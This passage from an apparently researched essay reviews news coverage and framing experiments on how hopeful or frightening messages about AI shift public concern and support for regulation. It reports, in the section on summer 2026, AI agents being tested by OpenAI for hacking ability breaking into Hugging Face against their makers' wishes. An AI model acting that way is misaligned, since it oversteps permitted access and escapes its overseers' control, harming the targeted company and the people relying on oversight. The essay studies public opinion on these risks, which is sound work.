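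On the chart, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the summit, then rose in late August 2025 along with searches about suicide. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a story about one child raised public interest in regulation more than years of warnings about a threat to everyone. They explain this partly by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The death of a child is easier to imagine than human extinction, which nobody can remember happening.

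The contrast in searches is large enough to suggest that the 2023 warnings attracted little curiosity beyond their first few weeks, but the data don't support a broader conclusion. Google Trends reports popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, not the number of searches, so one large peak makes every other line look flat. "AI suicide" is also an obvious search after a news report, whereas someone worried about extinction might search for "will AI kill us" or the name of a signatory. Three years of repeated warnings could also have made people more receptive to regulation by the time of Raine's death, and search data would not show it.

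### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists now had an actual loss of control to report. In August, AFP ran the headline *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

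In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI could kill all humans. NDTV (September 2026) pointed out that he left before his shares in the company vested. He gave up money by leaving, which weakens the argument of critics who regard talk of doom as marketing.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Much of the reaction was to these remedies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and that Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat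 (September 2026). Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported the same month. Even so, Altman and Amodei were briefing the United Nations Security Council by 23 September.

Unlike in 2023, the debate was partly about what to do, and it included a president and the heads of the largest AI companies. The break-in also gave the public an example of AI agents acting against their makers' wishes, which earlier warnings had lacked. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about the availability heuristic, this example should have made the danger easier to believe.

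It is less clear whether ordinary people paid attention. The data on their searches end in September 2025, and no one appears to have published a comparable series for 2026. Simon's count of news stories stops just before the break-in. Nobody died in the attack, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face, so it may have seemed like a technical matter to them, unlike the death of a teenager. Opinion polls from the autumn are a better guide to the attack's effect than the number of powerful people who commented.

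### Science fiction as help and hindrance

Many people who read news stories about a machine escaping its makers' control will already have seen something similar in a film. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In a 2016 American poll, only 19% had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Campaigners therefore don't have to explain what an AI takeover would look like.

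People also remember the rest of the film, including what Trippenbach and colleagues call its charismatic heroes and killer robots. The heroes may undermine a serious warning as much as the robots do, because in most of these films a few brave people defeat the machine, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would be no real fight.

Fiction also offers benevolent machines, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Jarvis, the computer in the Marvel films. Brewer and colleagues note that menacing AI may be more common on screen, although the writers who say so have not counted systematically. If they are right, people who propose a friendly AI have fewer familiar examples than people who warn of a hostile one. The friendly examples are machines with human personalities, a picture of AI that the Singularity Institute was trying to correct in 2001.

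Hopeful stories about AI can worry people. Stephen Cave and colleagues wrote that Western stories about AI tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. Cave and Kanta Dihal examined more than 300 news articles, books and films and identified eight recurring themes, four hopes and four fears. For example, the hope that machines will free people from work is paired with the fear that they will make people obsolete. When Cave and colleagues presented the eight themes to people in Britain, a strong majority of the themes caused more concern than excitement, according to Kelley and colleagues. Since only four were fears, at least one of the hopes must have worried people more than it excited them. A charity that promises a superintelligence that will take care of everyone could therefore alarm some readers, even without mentioning extinction.

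Fiction's effect on opinion seems to depend on what else people hear. Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only in combination with other influences, such as following technology news and talking to others about technology. A film about a murderous computer may lead one viewer to find a news report more frightening and another to take it less seriously.

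### Whose hopes and fears the media report

Much of the talk about AI in the news comes from a few executives. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation and Anthropic's 'good guy' play isn't changing that* (2026) draws on 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets. Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27% and Huang 13%. Amodei, who spoke most about risk, received 4%. His company, Anthropic, emphasised safety but did not receive much more favourable coverage than its rivals.

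*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compares the hopes and fears of influential people in AI with those of the public. The researchers asked 330 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, to write down their own hopes and fears about AI. They also extracted hopes and fears from Time magazine's interviews with the 100 people on its 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The table shows the five most common themes in each group, with the number of mentions.

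| | The public | AI influencers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
| 2 | Better healthcare and other social services (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| 3 | Irresponsible use, such as crime and surveillance (66) | Irresponsible use, and the need for regulation (11) |
| 4 | Help with repetitive tasks (65) | Innovation across industries (10) |
| 5 | More misinformation (55) | Global conflict (8) |

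Neither list includes extinction. Moreira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control while influencers emphasise regulation. They may be relying on another part of the study, in which participants chose between pairs of the influencers' hopes and fears. Someone who would not think of losing control of AI unprompted may well pick it from a pair. This matters for campaigners because people can agree that a danger is serious when somebody mentions it and still worry mostly about their jobs.

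The comparison has some weaknesses. The influencers were talking to journalists about their own work, which probably made them less likely to bring up a general fear of AI. It is also hard to be sure which way the public leaned. Its self-reported hopefulness averaged 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10, which Moreira and colleagues read as mild optimism. They write that they subtracted fear from hope, but their printed formula does the reverse.

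Influencers under 38 were closest to the public in what they considered important. Older influencers were furthest away, and billionaires and people who worked in Silicon Valley also matched the public poorly. The three men who dominated coverage in 2025 are all billionaires, so the people journalists quote most often about AI may be among the least representative of their readers.

Some critics make a similar complaint about coverage of the people who warn of extinction. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that reporters rarely mention how much of this work Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried have funded. Readers should know about the funding, although it doesn't show whether the warnings are true. They should also know when everyone quoted in an article is selling the product, because the American dailies covered AI most favourably in such articles.

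## Experiments comparing AI's benefits with its dangers

Researchers can't tell from counts of news articles whether hopeful or frightening articles change people's minds, partly because people choose what they read. In experiments, researchers assign different texts to different people and then ask everyone the same questions. Several teams have compared AI's benefits with its dangers this way. On the whole, people who read about the benefits end up viewing AI slightly more favorably than people who read about the dangers. This effect helps anyone who sells AI, but not necessarily a group that wants to restrain it.

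### Random assignment and effect size

If a computer assigns the texts at random, people who already like technology, pessimists, and people who have just lost a job will each be spread roughly evenly across the groups. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the text or from chance.

To judge whether chance is a plausible explanation, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the texts had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. In a very large sample even a trivial difference can be significant, so they also report an effect size. A common one is Cohen's d:

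d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary. If d is 0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect, the two groups' answers overlap almost completely.

### One sentence and a picture

In March 2020, Bingaman and colleagues gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. A quarter of them read nothing else. Another quarter also read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI can make people safer, improve their lives and solve many of the world's problems. The third group instead read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The last group read both sentences in random order.

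The researchers also assigned pictures at random. Some people saw Amazon's Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, some saw two friendly-looking robots, some saw killer robots from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and the rest saw no picture. The four texts and four picture conditions made 16 combinations.

Support for AI averaged 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. The gap was statistically significant, and Bingaman and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.17, although their averages imply something closer to 0.20. If the effect is 0.17 and answers follow a bell curve, about 57 in every 100 readers of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable to AI than the average reader of the frightening one, compared with 50 if the sentences made no difference.

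People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, halfway between the averages of the other two groups, and neither of those averages differed significantly from 2.50. With only about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 0.09. It therefore shows that the choice of sentence matters a little, but not whether the hopeful sentence attracted people, the frightening one put them off, or both.

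Those who read both sentences averaged 2.55, which did not differ significantly from the average for those who read either sentence alone. Bingaman and colleagues had expected the two messages to cancel out, as earlier research on other subjects suggested, but the original effect was so small that they would have had trouble detecting whether it had disappeared.

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence appeared with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence appeared with the film villains. This gap is more than twice as large as the gap between the sentences alone, but chance has probably exaggerated it because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each.

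Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from a picture of a robot until they read a sentence explaining it. Readers who saw the robots with the warning were the least favourable to AI, which is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI and fear that pictures of killer robots will make them look ridiculous. This result would be surprising if the pictures had made readers laugh off the warning, but the researchers did not ask whether readers believed it.

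### Trust in a chatbot

Longer texts do not seem to produce much larger effects, at least on trust. In August 2025, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran two experiments in Germany using adapted news articles (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026). The 862 people in the first experiment read about a study in which a chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. One version stressed progress and the chatbot's usefulness to society, while the other stressed uncertainty, possible harm and the problem of who would be accountable.

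The main result was that the progress version raised trust in AI as a source of scientific information by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but this figure applies only to the third of participants whose article described the chatbot plainly. The researchers had also varied that description. When the article called the chatbot warm and empathetic, the advantage of the progress version shrank to about 0.03, and when it called the chatbot precise and objective, the advantage disappeared. A reassuring description of the chatbot apparently had the same effect as a hopeful article.

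In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted the bot. Silva Luna and colleagues did find a tiny indirect effect. People who had read the hopeful article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the bot more, which raised trust by about 0.05 points.

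Hope made no detectable difference in either experiment. These results suggest that any benefit of positive messages comes from frightening people less, rather than from inspiring hope, which is the explanation their supporters often give. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effects of the articles, because the researchers could randomly assign articles but not emotions. People who felt less afraid may have been more willing to trust a chatbot for other reasons.

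Neither experiment had a group that read a neutral article, so it is impossible to tell whether the hopeful articles raised trust or the articles about risk lowered it. Many participants may also have paid little attention. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but they relaxed this rule before analysing the data because it would have removed about three-quarters of the sample. Careless answers usually make real effects look smaller, so the articles may have influenced attentive readers more than these figures suggest.

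### Strong effects on beliefs, weak effects on policy

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans from an online panel on their beliefs about AI and their opinions on policy. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if governments also adopted energy-saving policies and cleaner power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. A control group read nothing.

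The texts had a large effect on people's beliefs about AI's environmental impact. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised the belief that AI will be good for the environment by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart. But the groups were less than 10 points apart when Brodeur and colleagues asked whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation.

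The negative text raised support for regulation 5.4 points above the control group's average of 41.7, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2 points. Brodeur and colleagues present both as findings in their abstract, but the decrease was not significant (p = 0.069). The increase was significant only because they had predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test, which counts differences in that direction alone. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of 0.053. The evidence for the 9.7-point gap between the positive and negative groups is much stronger.

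Of the policies tested, the positive text had its clearest effect on support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI. It raised support by 15.4 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3. This is partly because the positive text was about buildings, which gave people a direct reason to favour the subsidy. A message seems to affect support for a policy most when the policy follows obviously from it.

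The negative text, which was about electricity use, also made people expect AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points. The positive text did not significantly change this expectation. A campaign about a limited, present harm might therefore make people more worried about AI as a whole. But the negative text covered AI in general, while the positive one was mostly about buildings, which could explain the difference.

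As consumers, people responded more to the positive text than to the negative one. The positive text made them more interested in a thermostat with AI and more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although it had not mentioned chatbots. The negative text changed neither, though people who read it expected to use chatbots less. Whether a text cited a scientist or a news report made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that credentials matter more than wording, but an unnamed scientist in a survey is very different from a famous professor asking a foundation for money.

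### How many people change their answer

Points on a scale from −100 to 100 are hard to picture. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, provide an easier example because one of their questions was whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Apart from a control group, everyone read one of three invented political statements:

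- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that the future was uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

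Out of 100 people like the participants, 64 would want politicians to act if they read nothing, and the other 36 would be against intervention or undecided. If all 100 read the pessimistic statement, about 71 would want action. That is seven more people, or about one in five of the 36. If they read the optimistic statement instead, about 61 would want action, three fewer than if they read nothing. The remaining 90 or so would answer the same way whichever statement they read.

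These are net figures, since a statement may put off a few people while persuading slightly more. Given the size of the groups, the pessimistic statement probably moved between four and nine people in 100, and the optimistic one between almost none and five. Still, moving seven people in 100 with three paragraphs would please most campaigners, especially in a close vote.

### Support for AI and support for restraining it

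These experiments measure two kinds of support, which can move in opposite directions. The table shows how far each text moved support from the control group's average.

| What people were asked about | Benefit text | Danger text |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, from 0 to 4 (Bingaman and colleagues) | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Subsidies for heating and cooling that use AI, from −100 to 100 (Brodeur and colleagues) | +15.4 | −6.3 |
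| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies, from −100 to 100 (Brodeur and colleagues) | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Whether politicians should intervene, in percentage points (Battiston and colleagues) | −2.6 | +6.7 |

Both of Brodeur and colleagues' figures for the danger text are statistically significant only when adjusted for participants' characteristics, but the overall pattern is consistent. A company that wants customers, subsidies and few rules gains from a benefit message in every row of the table. An organisation that wants to halt AI development would do better with the danger text.

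A laboratory that proposes to build friendly AI is in a more awkward position, because it may want both public money for its research and strict rules for less careful competitors. Talking mainly about the diseases that a benevolent AI will cure may win support for the research but make the rules look less necessary. When MIRI stopped asking for help with beneficial AI and began to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, the hopeful wording that had suited its research would have been a poor way to argue for the ban.

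The evidence that messages about AI's dangers raise support for restraint is stronger than the evidence that messages about its benefits lower it. Brodeur and colleagues' result for the positive text could be due to chance, and Battiston and colleagues found only a small fall in the demand for intervention. When they asked people to choose from nine specific policies, the optimistic statement slightly raised support for constraining large technology companies, by about as much as the other statements did, though the result was of borderline significance. Perhaps any political statement about AI reminds people that these companies are powerful.

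A message that combines hope with danger can increase support for both promoting AI and controlling it. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement increased the demand for intervention, and it also raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.6 points, about as much as the optimistic statement did. Of the texts in these experiments, this one is most like a friendly AI proposal, because it acknowledged a danger, offered a response and kept the benefits. But the danger was unemployment, and the response was ordinary labour policy, which voters find much easier to imagine than a benevolent superintelligence.

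A survey in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to want regulation, while their political ideology made no significant difference. The survey cannot show that worry about AI caused the support for regulation, but together with the experiments it makes that explanation more likely.

### From one reading to a campaign

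Battiston and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their opinions. They wrote three petitions to match the three statements and offered participants a link to sign one on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points. The balanced statement therefore made people less likely to say they would act themselves, even though it made them more likely to say politicians should act. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why politicians had said so little about AI. It is also a reason not to treat agreement in a survey as a sign that people will give time or money, and none of these experiments asked for a donation.

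All the participants answered within minutes of reading, so nobody knows how many still held their new opinion a week later. A campaign can repeat its message, whereas Bingaman and colleagues used a single sentence. They point out that repeated messages, or messages about risks to the reader personally, might have had stronger effects. But a campaign also has opponents, and most participants in these experiments were given only one side. The two studies that presented both sides in one text give some idea of what effect a reply might have. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, describing AI's benefits as well as its dangers cut the increase in demand for intervention from 6.7 points to 4.0.

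The effects may also depend on how much people have already heard about AI. In Battiston and colleagues' control group, only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction. The pessimistic statement had more influence on people who initially viewed AI and automation favourably, and the optimistic one on people who initially viewed them unfavourably, presumably because the content was new to them. All the experiments took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People who have since followed months of argument about AI may have less to learn from a short hopeful or frightening text.

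Finally, most of the dangers were much milder than human extinction. Participants read about present harms involving jobs, electricity and a chatbot's medical advice. Bingaman and colleagues' sentence mentioned the end of humanity, but only after "many dangers" and disrupted lives, so the effect of mentioning humanity's end alone is unknown. Someone who readily believes that AI uses a lot of electricity may find it absurd that AI could kill everyone. A message about extinction might therefore have less effect than these did, or far more if it convinced them.

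## Experiments with warnings of human extinction

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested a fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article about AI catastrophe on 1,200 Americans. This experiment comes closest to directly comparing a warning of doom with a hopeful plan.

### The Oxford experiment on fear and hope

The student randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The control group read nothing, and each of the other three read a different article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

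The hopeful and mixed articles were both remedy messages, because they described the danger and the work to prevent it. The mixed article put the danger first and the plan second, as many friendly AI proposals do. The fearful article was a warning message. The experiment therefore made the right comparison, between warning and remedy messages, but its remedy was risk reduction in general. Readers might have found a plan for a benevolent superintelligence harder to believe.

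Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised these ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% answered "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 6 people out of 300 compared with 27. The share of fearful-article readers who answered "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Answers to the other questions about existential risk, including how likely it was within five and ten years, followed the same pattern.

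The fearful article produced far fewer answers at the bottom of the scale. It should have produced more if many people had reacted to the extinction warning by dismissing it.

The articles' effect on support for regulation depended on the policy. The student asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and medical devices. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so it does not show that the articles worked equally well.

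The wording of the question may also have narrowed the gap. It compared AI with drugs, which presented a familiar remedy to everyone, including people whose article had focused on the danger. A campaigner can do much the same by warning people and then asking them to support a particular law.

Support for a six-month pause on some AI development rose most after the fearful article. A pause is more drastic than a new agency, and people who had just read about promising safety work presumably saw less need for it. Older people and women were more likely to support a pause, whichever article they had read.

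People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk and start a conversation about it in the next six months. Both effects were fairly small, and both were on intentions rather than actions. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, most people who intended to sign did not.

### Why the articles had different effects

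The student also asked participants what they had felt while reading, how credible they found the article and how effective they thought regulation would be. Researchers use answers like these in mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator. In its simplest form:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

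Here a is the article's effect on the mediator, such as fear, and b is how much the outcome changes with each extra point of the mediator among people who read the same article. The direct effect is the part of the article's effect on the outcome that the mediator does not account for.

Two mediators, such as fear and credibility, can have opposite effects on how readers rate a risk. Suppose that a fearful article makes readers 1.5 points more afraid than a hopeful one does, and that each extra point of fear goes with a risk rating 0.4 points higher. Fear then adds 0.6 points to the rating (1.5 × 0.4). If readers also find the fearful article 0.5 points less credible, and each point of credibility goes with a rating 0.4 points higher, the lost credibility subtracts 0.2 points (0.5 × 0.4). If the articles affect ratings only through fear and credibility, the fearful one raises the rating by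 0.4 points more than the hopeful one. The difference would be 0.6 points if readers found both equally credible.

The Oxford results followed this pattern. The fearful article raised risk perception most, mainly because it caused more fear, although its lower credibility reduced the effect. Readers who felt more fear also supported regulation more, which should have favoured the fearful article. The hopeful article made up for this at least partly because its readers found it more credible and thought that regulation would be more effective. Feeling hopeful does not seem to have been the reason. Support for the pause was higher among readers who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope.

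This part of the analysis supports the extended parallel process model, in which perceived efficacy also matters. But the model's main prediction is about people who already believe in the danger, and the student did not ask participants about their beliefs before they read the articles. The student suggested that a later study ask the same people before and after reading.

Another weakness of mediation analysis, including in the German chatbot experiments, is that researchers cannot randomly assign fear or confidence in regulation. Someone who trusts the government may expect regulation to work and also support it, whichever article they read. Supporting regulation may also make people more confident that it will work. Ashkinaze and colleagues recognised this problem in their story-writing experiments, which measured the mediator and the outcome together. They called their results consistent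 with an indirect effect but did not claim to have identified one. A better test would give everyone the same warning and also show a randomly chosen half evidence that safety rules work.

A reader of the student's summary also objected that there was only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student agreed that there were other differences, and said that writing all three articles personally and measuring readers' emotions were meant to limit the problem. It was the student's first study of this kind, completed in one summer. The student said it tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and that choosing the statistical analysis was difficult. The effect of fear on risk perception is the most trustworthy result, because it appeared on several measures. The explanation for the hopeful article's success with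 regulation is much less certain.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones. In a mediation analysis, vividness accounted for the difference. If the fearful Oxford article was also the most vivid, some of the effect credited to fear may be due to vividness.

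The choice of argument may also matter. In AI Impacts' informal survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best, ahead of those about dangerous new AI agents. But when people rated how compelling the arguments were, the average ratings, including the one for a control argument, all fell within one point of each other, so the ranking is weak evidence.

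The fearful article may also seem more credible now. According to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), focus group participants no longer saw catastrophic warnings as implausible once they had heard about the Hugging Face break-in.

### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Even if warnings of extinction raise concern about extinction, some critics think they draw attention away from more urgent problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 Nature editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In Scientific American that year, Hanna and Bender similarly argued for focusing on the harm AI already does.

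Voters and lawmakers can think about only so many problems, and this is the usual basis for arguing that warnings of extinction distract them from biased algorithms or faked images. But time spent on extinction does not necessarily come at the expense of those issues, because it might otherwise have gone to a subject unrelated to AI. Worrying about AI for one reason may also make people more alert to its other dangers.

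In other versions of the argument, talk of extinction does harm by attracting investment to AI or by giving technology executives a prominent role in policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that each version works only if the talk causes the investment or prominence, and these in turn draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it probably increased the talk of extinction too. The argument about executives is stronger, because executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract lawmakers from present harms.

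Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the version about individual people's concerns. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Everyone except the control group saw five headlines, each with a few introductory lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate risks to society, and a third about its benefits. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

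Participants in the first experiment said how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up a problem's likelihood with its seriousness. In the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the answers, compared with no headlines.

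| What participants judged | First experiment (3,000 Americans) | Second experiment (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | Third experiment (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, from 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same, from 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, from 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same, from 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
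| Likelihood of immediate risks, from 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks, from 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four of 69 tests would be expected to produce a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so a stricter standard was needed.

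The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points, the same rise as if 28 people in every 100 had moved up by one point and the rest had not moved. In the first experiment, the headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, rather than distracting them from those harms. This effect was weaker in the third experiment.

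The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for the critics, though its adjusted p-value of 0.051 was just short of significance. The headlines might have made present harms seem minor compared with human extinction, even to people who still expected those harms to happen. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. But the control group also rated statements about existential risks, which may have reminded them of the subject and hidden part of any difference between the groups, so a small effect is still possible.

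People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because no outcome could have a larger impact than human extinction, but it fits the earlier evidence that people are insensitive to scale.

Together, the experiments refute the idea that reading about extinction generally makes people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The paper's title slightly overstates the finding, given the result for impact. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the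 paper by publicly saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

This finding does not settle whether talking about other AI risks makes people take extinction less seriously. That matters to an organisation that worries about extinction but talks about jobs and children because those subjects are more popular. Its audience might conclude that AI is dangerous in general, or that ordinary rules about chatbots and employment would be enough.

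### Money and the attention of policymakers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from AI's present harms, but the results may not apply to institutions. A foundation has to divide a limited budget between causes, whereas a person can more easily worry about several at once. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

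The evidence from 2023, when warnings of extinction first became prominent, is mixed on whether they distract from present harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered risks to democracy, human rights and fairness. This looks like distraction, although the organisers argued that other national and international bodies were better placed to address present harms. But President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Narayanan thinks campaigners on the two kinds of risk have often benefited from each other's work since then, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

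Groups that work on present harms had no obvious trouble raising money either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the CAIS statement on extinction, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, and donors were growing more interested in all aspects of AI. The league might have received more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Evidence from grants and laws can rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms, but not a modest loss.

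### Tests of real news coverage

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of such risks, tested articles and videos that people might have come across anyway, whereas experimenters usually write or rewrite their own texts. Its tests are older and cruder than Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first test, which Alexia Georgiadis conducted with 500 American and Dutch participants. Each of ten groups of 50 watched or read one item. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, an opinion article in The Washington Post and two articles in the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century before and after seeing their item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

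Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of them put AI higher on the list afterwards or added it for the first time. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test counted anyone who moved AI down the list as unaffected. If people had just given slightly different answers the second time, the upward changes would have counted as successes and the downward ones would have been ignored. The average estimate of extinction risk does not have this flaw, since decreases cancel out increases.

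The second test, in April 2023, used seven items and 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average estimate rose most, by 11 percentage points, after people read an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine. The article gave one of the starkest warnings in the press and called for AI development to be shut down. Another Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by only about 4 points. Yudkowsky's stark message evidently did not put off most of the people who read it.

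The Observatory thought that trusted sources worked better. Among participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, more than 80% expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. The two Fox News items also raised concern the least. But only 50 participants saw each item, so the gap between 52% becoming more aware after The Economist's article and 48% after CNN's video is a difference of two people.

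The same participants also said whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who said yes rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-imposed pause, if the laboratories did not act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC videos, in which professors Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued specifically for a pause. Viewers may have trusted the professors, or a message may win the most support for a policy when it explains why that policy is needed. Yudkowsky's article raised estimates of the risk more than the videos did, but it was less effective at winning support for this particular pause.

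None of these tests had a control group. People who estimate the chance of extinction, watch a video about it and then estimate it again can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The participants also came from the online panel Prolific, whose members are unusually liberal and educated, as a commenter on Otto's summary pointed out. The Existential Risk Observatory has since repeated its question about the most likely causes of human extinction, without showing people anything first. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory warns that the latest figure means little by itself, but the rise suggests that an experiment today would include fewer people who have never considered the danger.

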